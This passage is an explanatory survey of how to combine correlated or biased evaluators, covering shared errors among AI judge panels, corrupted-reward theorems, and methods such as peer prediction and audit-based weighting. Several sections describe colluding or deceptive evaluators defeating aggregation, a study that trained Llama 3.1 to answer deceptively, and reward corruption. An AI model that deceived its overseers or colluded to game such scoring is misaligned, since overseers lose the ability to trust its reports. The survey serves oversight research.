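*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured φ for nine language models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main task (MNLI), each model read two sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The 1,000 items were drawn equally from those with low, medium and high disagreement among people. The right answer was the majority label of 100 human annotators, and the models got between 28% and 36% of items wrong.

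The average φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes (95% interval 2.07 to 2.31). All nine were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51, whereas nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on less than one. On 29 of the 51, all nine chose the same wrong label, so 9% of their unanimous verdicts were wrong, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges.

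Hard items could produce this pattern even if the judges shared no bias. To test this, Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items with similar levels of human disagreement, and φ fell to 0.06, so difficulty for people explains little of the correlation. Items that people find easy may still mislead language models, but the panel is wrong whether its errors come from such items or from a shared bias.

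The human labels are a more serious concern. Of the 51 items, 36 came from the third with the most human disagreement, and on 22 no label was chosen by even half the annotators. If a reference label is wrong, all the judges who answered correctly appear to have made the same mistake. Afrin and Shihab show that noise in the reference looks exactly like an error shared by all judges. For example, if nine independent judges have an error variance of 1 and the reference has a noise variance of 0.5, φ appears to be 0.33 and the panel seems to be worth 2.5 votes. But Kohli still found only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, so doubtful labels probably aren't the main cause.

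Kohli repeated the test on two more sentence tasks (SNLI and AlphaNLI) and on RewardBench, where judges pick the better of two chatbot responses. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for several ways of combining the votes. The last column shows how often the majority would be right in a simulation where the same judges erred independently.

| Task | Effective votes | Majority | Dawid–Skene | Weighted by accuracy | Weighted by correlation | Best single judge | Majority if independent |
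|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0 | 70.7 | 72.2 | 72.4 | 71.8 | 94.0 |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7 | 77.6 | 77.7 | 78.4 | 84.2 | 91.7 |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7 | 89.5 | 88.7 | 86.2 | 91.2 | 96.3 |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7 | 92.7 | 92.7 | 94.1 | 95.5 | 99.5 |

Weighting the judges helped little, even though the accuracy and correlation weights used known answers. Correlation weights, which favour judges whose errors overlap less with the others', gained 1.4 points on RewardBench but lost 2.5 on AlphaNLI. The best single judge beat every combination on three of the four tasks, but a developer would need known answers to identify it.

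Choosing judges didn't help much either. Removing any one of six judges from the MNLI panel made the majority more accurate, but the largest gain, from removing Gemini 2.5 Pro, was only 1.3 points. Keeping only the best judge from each developer left seven judges worth 1.93 votes, below the average of 2.09 for seven judges from this panel. The best judges tended to fail on the same hard items. Pairs from the same developer had a φ of about 0.44, only slightly above the 0.39 for other pairs. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference, and asking judges to reason step by step lowered the panel's worth to 1.94 votes.

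### Do other AI models share errors too?

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found the same tendency across 71 models answering four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. Among 349 models on a second set of questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models shared more errors, even after controlling for developer and model design. Kohli's judges are no longer the newest models, but this result gives little reason to expect better models to err more independently.

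Shared errors also distort grading. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, those less accurate than the grading model scored too high, because the mistakes they shared with it counted as correct.

A panel of correlated judges can still be useful, but it doesn't always beat its best member. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of AI labelling for e-commerce, 21 judge configurations were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel beat each of them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that failed chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

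Whether majority voting helps depends partly on how accurate the individual models are. Chen (2026) tested every trio from a pool of 15 models in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* On a hard benchmark, majority voting scored on average 10 points below the trio's best member, because weaker models outvoted it. When the models were about equally accurate, a mixed trio beat three answers from the best model by about 2.7 points.

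Chen also proves that pairwise correlations don't determine how often all evaluators are wrong together. Suppose three evaluators are each wrong on half of all items, and the errors of every pair have a correlation of 0. In one version, either exactly one evaluator or all three are wrong on each item. The four possible outcomes are equally likely, so the majority is right 75% of the time. In another, either none or exactly two are wrong, again with four equally likely outcomes, so the majority is right only 25% of the time. The effective number of votes is 3 in both cases.

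Models fail together more often than their pairwise correlations suggest. All 67 models in Chen's larger pool failed on 17 of 330 maths problems, whereas a standard statistical model fitted to those correlations predicted about 7. No method that picks one of the models' answers can get such problems right. Chen also gave models 79 science questions with and without multiple-choice options. At least one model answered each question correctly with the options, but all the models failed on ten without them. However, five AI judges graded the free answers, so the grading may also contain shared errors.

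### Are human annotators more independent?

Kohli estimated that ten human labels per item were worth 5.8 independent votes on MNLI, 4.8 on SNLI and 4.0 on AlphaNLI. The formula gives average correlations of about 0.08, 0.12 and 0.16. With those correlations, nine people would be worth 5.5, 4.6 and 3.9 votes, roughly 1.6 to 2.5 times as many as the nine AI judges were worth.

The comparison favours people in two ways. The right answer was the majority view of the same annotators, so a mistake that most of them made counted as correct. A widespread taste for flattery, for example, would not show up in these figures. Kohli also drew the ten labels at random from each item's pool, which treats annotators as interchangeable and hides any groups who consistently make the same mistakes. The evidence therefore suggests that people's mistakes vary more than those of AI judges, but it does not suggest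 that people lack shared biases.

### How copies fool agreement-based methods

Suppose five evaluators judge items with two equally common answers. Three are copies of one evaluator with an accuracy of 0.6, such as the same model under three names. The other two have an accuracy of 0.7 and err independently of everyone else. As before, C is twice the agreement rate minus 1.

| Pair | Agreement | C |
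|---|---|---|
| Two copies | 100% | 1 |
| A copy and an independent evaluator | 54% | 0.08 |
| The two independent evaluators | 58% | 0.16 |

Applying the three-evaluator formula to two copies and one independent evaluator gives

- for each copy, m² = 1 × 0.08/0.08 = 1, so the estimated accuracy is 1
- for the independent evaluator, m² = 0.08 × 0.08/1 = 0.0064, so m = 0.08 and the estimated accuracy is 0.54.

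The copies look perfectly accurate, and the better evaluator looks barely more accurate than chance. A learner that relied on these estimates would always follow the copies and be right 60% of the time. A simple majority vote would do the same. A learner that counted the copies as a single vote would be right 74% of the time.

Knowing each evaluator's true accuracy doesn't always correct for shared mistakes. With the log-odds weights for independent evaluators, three copies of the same evaluator have a total weight of 1.22, so the two better evaluators, with a total of 1.69, can still outvote them. Five copies would have a total weight of 2.03 and would always outvote the two better evaluators.

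*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) constructs a more extreme case with three judges, two of whom tend to vote together. For one combination of votes, a method that is given each judge's error rates but assumes independence assigns one answer a probability of 97%, when the true probability is 4%. This combination appears on only about one item in 400, but the paper also proves that larger panels don't necessarily remove the problem. If judges tend to vote together when one particular answer is right, they will sometimes all be wrong together. An independence-based method then makes errors on a fixed share of items, however many judges there are and even if each is better than chance.

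Asking for repeated reviews can create the same false confidence. Suppose half of all labels are wrong, and reviewers approve 80% of correct labels and 40% of wrong ones. If reviews were independent, each approval would double the odds that a label is right, to 1,024 to 1 after ten approvals. But suppose reviewers share a bias toward a third of the wrong labels, approving those 80% of the time and the other wrong labels 20% of the time. The average is still 40%, but the true odds never exceed 3 to 1, however many approvals a label gets, because reviewers approve the favored third as often as correct labels.

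Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, prove that updating that assumes independence can lead to arbitrarily high confidence in a wrong label in this way. Their method keeps both explanations open and chooses whether to seek another review, a fresh label or a final ruling. A fresh label helps if the bias affects it differently from a review. But the method is optimal only if the developer already knows how the bias affects each kind of check.

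### Grouping evaluators that err together

Different trios in the copied-evaluator example give conflicting results. With one copy and the two independent evaluators, the formula returns the correct accuracies, 0.6 and 0.7. With two copies in the trio, it rates each copy as perfect. *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (2020) proposes using such conflicts to detect correlated errors. This test doesn't show which trio's results are correct, and it misses errors that all the evaluators share. If all the evaluators were noisy copies of one mistaken source, every trio would give consistent results, because the formula would measure how closely each evaluator follows the source.

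*Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers* (Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues, 2015) presents a method for finding the groups. It assumes that each evaluator depends on the truth only through one hidden source, and that different sources err independently. For four evaluators i, j, k and l with different sources and balanced answers, Cᵢⱼ × Cₖₗ should equal Cᵢₗ × Cₖⱼ. The method scores each pair by how badly this equation fails across all choices of the other two evaluators, then groups together evaluators with high pairwise scores. It can then treat each group as a single source.

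The method for grouping evaluators needs enough independent sources. In the copied-evaluator example, the two independent evaluators get a score three times as high as the pair of copies, so the method would group the wrong evaluators. The votes are equally consistent with the copies always being right and the other two sharing mistakes. Jaffe and colleagues' guarantee for the score requires more than three groups. With three or fewer, the developer needs outside knowledge, such as which judges run on the same underlying model.

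### Modelling a shared hidden cause

A method can assume that a few hidden causes affect many evaluators at once, instead of sorting evaluators into groups. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) models judges' scores as the result of true quality, shared influences such as length, and a few direct links between particular judges. It separates the direct links from the hidden causes, treats the strongest hidden cause as quality, and weights each judge by how closely its scores follow that cause.

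CARE therefore assumes that quality affects the judges' scores more than any shared bias does. If length had the largest effect, CARE would treat length as quality. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings as a safeguard. On a set of peer reviews, one of the weaker hidden causes had a correlation of 0.49 with review length, which suggests that CARE can detect a real bias.

With 11 to 20 small language models as judges, CARE had the lowest error on all six scoring datasets, 5% to 33% lower than plain averaging. For yes-or-no judgements and preferences, a variant that compares three groups of judges beat every older method on five of six datasets. On one set of summaries, it was right 81% of the time, compared with 72% for the best older method. The variant designed for continuous scores did worse than majority voting on three of these six datasets.

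Balasubramanian and colleagues instead give each pair of judges a number for how strongly they vote together, which can differ depending on the right answer. Compared with a weighted vote that assumes judges err independently, this raised the accuracy of six judges from 82% to 90% at judging relevance, from 72% to 79% at detecting toxic comments, and from 61% to 68% at checking summaries. Six judges form 15 pairs, so the method has 15 numbers to estimate for each possible answer and needs many items, though not their correct labels. These gains are much larger than those in Kohli's tests, which didn't include either method. But the main results for both methods leave out the best single judge, which was the hardest baseline to beat in Kohli's tests.

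*VoirDire* (2026) tests for shared biases by changing responses in controlled ways and recording how the judges' scores shift. It then discounts score differences that follow the same pattern. This requires developers to know which features shouldn't matter and to change them without affecting quality.

### Choosing judges who differ

A developer might also try to avoid shared errors by using judges from different model families. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why this may achieve little. If two judges accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, they both accept the same false claim at a rate of

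p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two judges each accept 25% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.36, both accept the same false claim 13.0% of the time. Lowering ρ to 0.26 reduces this to 11.1%, while keeping ρ at 0.36 and lowering each judge's error rate to 20% reduces it to 9.8%. Diversity therefore helps only if the more diverse judges are about as accurate as the ones they replace.

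Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models by training simple classifiers to read true-or-false verdicts from the models' internal activity. With one type of classifier, the correlation was 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, but the rate of shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation was also lower for pairs from different families, but their rate of shared errors was higher, at 8.9% against 8.4%. Knowing which family judges come from is therefore a poor substitute for measuring which ones make the same mistakes.

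### Measuring shared errors on known answers

The most direct way to measure the correlation between evaluators' errors is to give them all the same items with known answers. Kohli's estimate settled after about 200 to 300 items, so the set need not be large. But the items must resemble those the evaluators will face later, since Chen found that just removing the answer options can create shared failures.

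The known answers also have to be reliable, because errors in them look like errors shared by the judges. Afrin and Shihab address this by using two references. They calculate the judges' errors once against each reference and measure how the two sets of errors vary together. The references' own errors then cancel on average if they are independent of each other and of the judges' errors. An exact computer check and a human rating would be a better pair of references than two similar language models.

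Gorbett and colleagues detect some shared errors without known answers by asking judges about opposite claims, for example whether 61 is less than 72 and, separately, whether it is greater. If two judges both accept both claims, they must share an error. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, this check caught between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in text answers. It misses every case where both judges accept the false claim and reject the true one, so a panel with a consistent shared bias can pass, and catching that bias requires an audit.

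## What can be recovered when most evaluators are wrong?

Without some assumption about how feedback goes wrong, no learner can be sure of finding the best policy. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) prove this in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* for a learner that moves between a finite number of *states*, each with a true reward between 0 and 1. In each state s, a *corruption function* Cₛ turns the true reward R*(s) into the reward the learner observes. One of their examples is a household robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum reward. The robot would get the same readings if the shower really were the best place to be and the sensor were wrong about everything else, such as baking cakes.

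### The mirror world

The result is a *no-free-lunch theorem*. If every reward function and every corruption function is possible, any learner's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible learner. The proof gives each world a mirror image:

1. Take a world with true reward R and corruption C. In its mirror, the true reward is R⁻(s) = 1 − R(s) and the corruption is C⁻ₛ(x) = Cₛ(1 − x).
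2. The observed reward in the mirror is Cₛ(1 − (1 − R(s))) = Cₛ(R(s)), the same as in the original. The learner therefore behaves identically in both worlds.
3. At each step, the true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1. Over t steps, the learner's two totals add up to t.
4. Let M and m be the highest and lowest totals that any policy can earn in the original. The highest total in the mirror is t − m, so the learner's two regrets add up to M + (t − m) − t = M − m. At least one of them is half of M − m or more, and M − m is the regret of the worst policy.

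In the example of the user with a false belief, the correction is worth 0.7 and the agreeing response 0.4. In the mirror world, the correction is worth 0.3 and the agreeing response 0.6. A learner that picks the correction with probability p loses 0.3 × (1 − p) per round in the original world and 0.3 × p in the mirror world. With p = 1/2 it loses 0.15 per round in both worlds, and any other p loses more in one of them.

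Limiting the number of corrupt states isn't enough to prevent large losses. Everitt and colleagues construct a case in which at most two states are corrupt, high rewards are common, and the learner can go to any state and stay there. A learner that knows all this and applies Bayes' rule can still lose 0.9 per step if ten states might be corrupt. It observes each state's reward only while it is in that state, so no other observation ever contradicts a high reward observed in a corrupt state.

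In such easy environments, a learner does better if it chooses at random among the states with high observed rewards instead of going to the highest. This is called *quantilisation*. If one state in a thousand is corrupt, it loses at most about 0.06 reward per step. It works because true high rewards greatly outnumber false ones, so it does not help when the majority is corrupt.

### When more than 2q observers are enough

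Everitt and colleagues get a much stronger result by letting the learner observe a state's reward from other states. The robot could ask someone in the kitchen about the value of standing in the shower, for example. Suppose that observations from at most q states are corrupt. The learner can then find the whole true reward function in a finite expected time if, for every state, it can observe the reward either

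- from at least one state that it knows to be safe, or
- from more than 2q different states.

A safe state gives the true reward directly. Otherwise, at most q of 2q + 1 observations are wrong, so at least q + 1 show the true reward and a majority vote recovers it. Under these conditions, a Bayesian learner's true regret also grows more slowly than time.

The theorem carries over to evaluators as follows:

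| Reward channel | Panel of evaluators |
|---|---|
| State whose reward the learner wants to know | Response to judge |
| State from which the learner observes it | Evaluator |
| Corrupt state | Biased evaluator |
| Safe state | Evaluator known to be reliable, or an audit |

If at most three of ten evaluators are biased, seven judgements of each response are enough to find the correct one by majority. Often the learner needs fewer, because any four evaluators who agree must include an unbiased one. If five may be biased, even all ten judgements can end in a tie. One evaluator whom the learner knows to be reliable would be enough, however many of the others are biased, if that evaluator judges every response.

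The comparison is imperfect because reliable observers in the theorem report the exact true reward. A learner with noisy evaluators would first have to average repeated scores. The theorem also counts an observer as corrupt if it is wrong about anything. If each evaluator has a different weak spot, they all count as corrupt, so q equals the size of the panel and the theorem guarantees nothing, even though a majority may be right about every response. Everitt and colleagues designed the assumption for faulty sensors, whose errors depend on where the robot is and not on what it asks about. They say human misjudgements probably need different assumptions.

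### Identical feedback, opposite best actions

*Learning When to Trust* (Ghasemi and Crowley) states an impossibility theorem for *contextual social bandits*, which are one-step problems with several evaluators. If fewer than half of the evaluators are honest, two worlds can produce identical feedback but have opposite best actions. A learner without outside information can't tell them apart, so in one of them its true regret over T rounds is at least ¼ΔμT. Here μ is the share of situations in which the other evaluators mislead the learner, and Δ is the true reward lost in those situations by choosing the wrong action.

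The printed proof doesn't establish this, because the feedback differs between its two worlds. The table shows the proof's construction for ten evaluators, with α = 0.3 and Δ = 0.3. Each cell gives the average score for action 1, then for action 2.

| | True reward | Three honest evaluators | Seven adversarial evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| World 0 | 0.65, 0.35 | 0.65, 0.35 | 0.35, 0.65 |
| World 1 | 0.35, 0.65 | 0.35, 0.65 | 0.35, 0.65 |

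Honest and adversarial evaluators report the same numbers in world 1 but split three to seven in world 0. A learner that had to decide between these two worlds could average each evaluator's scores and check whether the evaluators disagree. If they do, action 1 is best, even though most evaluators prefer action 2.

According to the proof, swapping the honest and adversarial scores leaves the overall mixture unchanged. But the adversaries' scores are the same in both worlds, so the swap never takes place. Having the adversaries reverse the truth in both worlds wouldn't fix this, because three evaluators would then favour action 1 in world 0 and seven would in world 1.

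A different construction does prove the theorem. Besides the honest evaluators, it uses an equally large group that tells the mirror story, and the rest of the panel is neutral. Moving to the other world swaps the roles of the first two groups and changes nobody's scores:

| Group | Scores in both worlds | Role in world 0 | Role in world 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, three evaluators | 0.65, 0.35 | Honest | Adversarial |
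| B, three evaluators | 0.35, 0.65 | Adversarial | Honest |
| C, four evaluators | 0.50, 0.50 | Neutral | Neutral |

Exactly three evaluators are honest in each world, and each evaluator now gives the same scores, with the same noise, in both. The learner therefore can't distinguish the worlds, even if each score is labeled with its evaluator. If it picks action 1 with probability p, it loses Δ(1 − p) in world 0 and Δp in world 1. At least one of these losses is Δ/2 or more, so true regret over T rounds is at least ½ΔμT in one of the worlds. With Δ = 0.3 and a tenth of situations in dispute (μ = 0.1), the bound is 15,000 over a million rounds.

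This bound is twice the published one, because the original proof also halves the regret one time too many. The repaired construction works for any α up to one half. At exactly one half, there are no neutral evaluators, and the construction is the case of 2q observers with q of them corrupt. The requirement of more than 2q observers therefore can't be relaxed without further information.

### Does it help to know that honest evaluators are outnumbered?

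Suppose three of ten evaluators consistently prefer action 1 and seven consistently prefer action 2. A learner that knows exactly three are honest can side with the three, so knowing the size of the honest group resolves the sign ambiguity. Similarly, a developer who had known about the adversarial majority in some of the TriTrust-PBRL simulations could have reversed the learned reward.

The learner must know fairly exactly how many evaluators are honest. If it knows only that *at least* three are, the group of seven could be the honest one. The evaluators who aren't honest must also all tell the same story, so that there are only two stories. Adversaries who knew the rule could defeat it by having three of them tell the mirror story while the other four stayed neutral.

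Dishonest evaluators can pass as honest more easily when there are more possible answers. Suppose that two of ten evaluators are honest, and that the panel splits into five pairs, each praising a different response. Judging by size, any pair could be the honest one. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) describes a general version of this attack for crowds that rate many items. The adversaries copy the honest raters' behaviour exactly, including their noise and level of agreement, except that they shuffle which item gets which rating. When honest raters are a minority, no analysis of the ratings can distinguish them from the adversaries.

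But only a limited number of such copies can exist. If a share α of the panel is honest and honest evaluators agree with one another, they form a group of at least that size. The panel can contain at most 1/α separate groups that large, which means three when α is 0.3 and five when it is 0.2, and one of these groups must contain the honest evaluators.

### Settling for a short list

In *list-decodable learning*, only a share α of the data is good, and the rest can be anything. The learner has to produce a short list of candidate answers, at least one of which is close to the truth. *List Learning with Attribute Noise* (2020) traces the idea to the 1950s, when Elias and Wozencraft proposed that the receiver of a badly garbled message should list all the messages that could have produced it.

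How close the best candidate comes depends on α. In estimating an average, the error often has to grow without limit as the good share approaches zero, according to the survey *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019). A longer list can buy back some of the accuracy. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) considers good data that follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. It proves that a list of about

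exp(log²(1/α) / ε²)

candidates, up to a constant in the exponent, can contain one within a distance ε of the true average. If that constant is 1 and a fifth of the data are good, the list has about 13 candidates for an error of 1 and 32,000 for an error of 0.5.

A list of candidate reward functions is sometimes enough to choose a good policy. Suppose three candidates remain. Each gives a reward of 1 to a different one of three responses and 0 to the other two, but all three give 0.8 to a fourth response. Choosing the fourth response earns 0.2 less than the best possible reward, whichever candidate is right. Choosing one of the first three at random earns 0.67 less on average. If no response does well under every candidate, the learner needs outside information.

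*Statistical Query Lower Bounds for List-Decodable Linear Regression* (2021) points out that a set of verified data too small to learn from directly can still be enough to pick the right candidate from a list. Suppose the right candidate passes every check and each wrong one has a 50% chance of failing each check, independently of the others. With five candidates, seven checks leave at most about a 3% chance that any wrong candidate survives. With 32,000 candidates, 20 checks are enough for the same result. According to *List Decodable Learning via Sum of Squares* (2019), Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant showed in 2017 that a method for learning from a small verified set yields a method for producing a short list, and vice versa.

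Steinhardt and colleagues apply this approach to finding the best items in a large set when only a share α of raters is reliable and the others may collude. Any two raters will probably have rated no items in common, so the method can't compare them directly. It first estimates each rater's full list of top items, using the fact that reliable raters' lists should be nearly identical. It then keeps the lists that best match a few ratings made by the developer. Reliable raters can be harsh or lenient as long as they put items in roughly the right order, but their errors must be independent.

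The number of ratings required per person does not grow with the size of the dataset, but the guarantee is far from practical. Suppose a fifth of raters are reliable, and the developer wants the top tenth of items with an average loss in quality of at most 0.1. Ignoring constants, the theorem requires about 6,000 ratings from the developer and 12.5 million from each rater. Steinhardt and colleagues say that raters could probably give fewer, but that the developer's number is close to the minimum.

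### Answers that are more popular than expected

A learner can also ask evaluators to predict how others will answer. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) ask respondents for this prediction along with their own answer, then select the *surprisingly popular* answer, the one that gets more votes than respondents predicted.

Their main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because they know Philadelphia as a large, historic city, but the capital is Harrisburg. In a simple model, two-thirds of people vote yes if the true answer is no, and 20 in 21 vote yes if it is yes. Everyone knows these figures and starts out thinking that yes is right with probability 7/12. Each person then treats their own vote as evidence.

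- For a yes voter, the probability that yes is right rises to 2/3. They predict a yes share of 2/3 × 20/21 + 1/3 × 2/3 = 86%.
- For a no voter, it falls to 1/6. They predict a yes share of 1/6 × 20/21 + 5/6 × 2/3 = 71%.

The average prediction is 81%, but only 67% vote yes. "No" is therefore more popular than expected, and it is correct.

The method doesn't always overturn the majority. The second row of the table similarly models the question of whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, where the correct answer is yes.

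| Question | Voted yes | Confidence of yes voters | Confidence of no voters | Average predicted yes share | Surprisingly popular |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia | 67% | 67% | 83% | 81% | No |
| Columbia | 67% | 67% | 83% | 42% | Yes |

The two questions have identical votes and confidence levels but different right answers, so no method that uses only votes and confidence can get both right. Telling the questions apart requires the predictions, which are the only responses that differ between them.

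The method works in the model because every prediction of the yes share lies between its value when yes is right and its value when yes is wrong. The actual share is one of those two values, so the right answer is always more popular than people predict. This requires each answer to be more common when it is right than when it is wrong, but the right answer doesn't need a majority. McCoy and Prelec (2017), in *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions*, give the example of an answer that 80% of people choose when it is right and 70% choose when it is wrong, so a 70% majority for it is evidence that it is wrong.

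Some biased evaluators meet this condition. The sycophantic evaluators described earlier pick the correction 30% of the time when it is better and 5% of the time when it isn't. Evaluators who understood this pattern would predict that between 5% and 30% of the panel would pick it, so with a large panel the method would choose the better response.

The method can overrule a majority that is poorly informed but not one that is lying, because adversaries violate the condition. If 70% of evaluators reverse the truth, the correction gets 30% of votes when it is better and 70% when it is worse, so the method picks the wrong response. In the repaired impossibility construction, the votes are the same in both worlds, so the method cannot distinguish them.

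The method also assumes that respondents predict honestly, as *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) highlights. Someone who wants an answer to win could predict very few votes for it, so that its actual share looks surprisingly high. Prelec and colleagues suggest discouraging this with a payment rule called the Bayesian truth serum, which rewards accurate predictions and surprisingly popular answers. Ranking several responses is also difficult in practice, because five responses have 120 possible orders and a full prediction would need a probability for each. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) looks for ways to extend the method to rankings.

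Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. Overall, it made 21% fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge, where most people expected answers to be split fairly evenly. A majority vote can be less accurate than the individual voters, as happened with expensive artworks. Art professionals know that such works are rare, and each allows for this, so the vote counts the same adjustment many times. When shown a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of putting it above $30,000, while a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time.

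### Do surprisingly popular answers help with AI judges?

In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) tried the surprisingly popular method on language models. They used past answers to estimate how often one model gives each answer, given another model's answer, rather than asking the models for predictions. They prove that if models err independently and each does at least as well as chance, the right answer's expected lead is no larger under this method than under majority voting. In a simulation with two options and four models that were right 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time, majority voting scored 85% and the surprisingly popular answer scored 80%.

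Their assumptions explain much of this. If every model tends towards the correct answer and their errors are independent, there is no widespread misconception to correct, and discounting expected votes discards good evidence. The result is weak evidence about panels whose members share a bias, the case the method was designed for.

Ai and colleagues then developed an "inverse" version of the idea, which uses the votes expected if the other models had given different answers. It scored 90% in the simulation. They also used the agreement data to estimate each model's accuracy and weight its votes accordingly, much as the methods for independent evaluators described earlier do.

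One of their tests comes close to the problem of a wrong majority. It used 13,886 questions from a standard multiple-choice benchmark on which at least two of four strong models had chosen the same wrong option. Majority voting was right on 17% of these questions, the inverse method on 19% and the estimated weights on 25%. The estimated weights therefore did better than majority voting, but no better than random guessing among four options.

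### Can rewards make honesty pay?

*Peer prediction* tries to make honest answers the most profitable ones, without checking them against the truth. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply it to language models. Several participants answer a question, and a separate model, called the expert, estimates how likely one participant's answer is before and after seeing another's. The participant whose answer the expert saw earns

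ln P(other's answer, given this answer) − ln P(other's answer)

The score is +0.69 if the answer doubles the probability that the expert gives to the other participant's answer, and −0.69 if it halves that probability.

Take a question with two equally likely answers and two participants who each privately know the right one 80% of the time, with independent errors. When both are honest, they agree on 68% of questions. An expert who knows this raises its estimate from 50% to 68% for an answer that matches the one it has seen, and lowers it to 32% for one that doesn't. The average scores are:

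| Behaviour | Agreement | Average score for each participant |
|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 68% | +0.07 |
| One reverses every answer | 32% | −0.21 |
| Both reverse every answer | 68% | +0.07 |

In the table, participants who lie together earn as much as they would by being honest, although one who lies alone earns less. Qiu and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an *equilibrium*, meaning no participant can gain by deviating from it alone, and that no other equilibrium gives a higher reward, though another can give the same reward. The theorem also assumes that all participants and experts share the same beliefs about how answers relate to one another. A second theorem relaxes this assumption for large groups whose members come from the same varied population, but neither theorem covers participants who collude.

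In the main experiment, Qiu and colleagues first trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to give deceptive answers. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores, using an expert with only 135 million parameters. This restored most of the lost accuracy and worked better than using ratings from a 7-billion-parameter judge. However, the scores came from groups of four participants, only one of which had instructions to deceive, so the experiment tested the method with a reliable majority.

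Other tests varied the number of deceivers among the four participants. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, honest participants outscored a single deceiver, but two or three deceivers outscored the honest participants. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest participants still outscored two deceivers, and the results with three were mixed. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert relies more on what it is shown because it can't work out the answer itself, which widens the gap between helpful and misleading answers.

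The theory doesn't explain why honest participants should score higher without a majority. If the expert's probabilities obey Bayes' rule, any two answers help to predict each other equally well, so an honest participant and a deceptive one would earn the same score from each other, as in the second row of the table. Yet when Qiu and colleagues paired an honest copy of a model with a deceptive one, the honest copy scored higher on between 44% and 81% of questions, depending on the models. Any advantage must come from how real models assign probabilities, or from the rounds in which the printed algorithm pairs an answer with itself.

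This advantage may not carry over to other experts or subjects. In one test, the correlation between an answer's score and its correctness was 0.19 with an expert of 0.5 billion parameters but −0.16 with one of 7 billion, so the larger expert tended to give wrong answers higher scores. Across groups of questions, the correlation between average score and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues recommend testing several experts on a small set of tasks with known answers before choosing one.

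## How does checking evaluators against known facts or safety rules work?

If a learner knows the right answer in a few cases, it can find out which evaluators get those cases right and trust them in the rest. Ghasemi and Crowley turned this idea into a method called *Epistemic Source Alignment* (ESA). They call the known answers axioms and give safety rules, physical constants and logical facts as examples. A rule against stepping into lava, for example, is easy to check. ESA uses such rules only to audit the evaluators, not to train the learner directly. The evaluators' scores also cover everything the rules leave out.

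### One step of the algorithm

Each of the M evaluators starts with the same weight, 1/M. After every action, the learner does the following:

1. It collects a score yₘ from each evaluator m.
2. With a small probability p, usually 0.1, it audits the evaluators by looking up the known value z of the action.
3. In an audit, evaluator m has a loss of ℓₘ = |yₘ − z|. The learner multiplies the evaluator's weight by e^(−ηℓₘ), then rescales all the weights to add up to 1. The learning rate η, usually 0.5, determines how harshly it punishes errors.
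4. It adds up wₘyₘ over all evaluators and treats this weighted score as the reward.

Any standard training method can use the weighted score. The weights are never negative, so ESA ignores a consistent liar, whereas TriTrust-PBRL would reverse the liar's judgements.

In the earlier example of the user with a false belief, the correction is worth 0.7 and the agreeing response 0.4. Suppose eight of ten evaluators add 0.5 to the agreeing response's score, and no scores are noisy. Each audit of an agreeing response then gives the biased evaluators a loss of 0.5 and the honest ones 0. With η = 0.5, each such audit multiplies the biased evaluators' weights by e^(−0.25) ≈ 0.78 relative to the honest evaluators' weights.

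| Audits of agreeing responses | Weight on biased evaluators | Weighted score of the agreeing response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 0.80 (wrong) |
| 4 | 60% | 0.698 |
| 8 | 35% | 0.58 |
| 20 | 3% | 0.41 |

The correction always scores 0.7, so it ranks first after four audits, long before the biased evaluators have lost all their influence. Auditing corrections would change nothing, because all ten evaluators score them accurately.

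### How fast does a biased majority lose its influence?

ESA works under a condition that Ghasemi and Crowley call *informational dominance*. Let lₘ be evaluator m's average loss in an audit. The condition requires a margin γ > 0 such that
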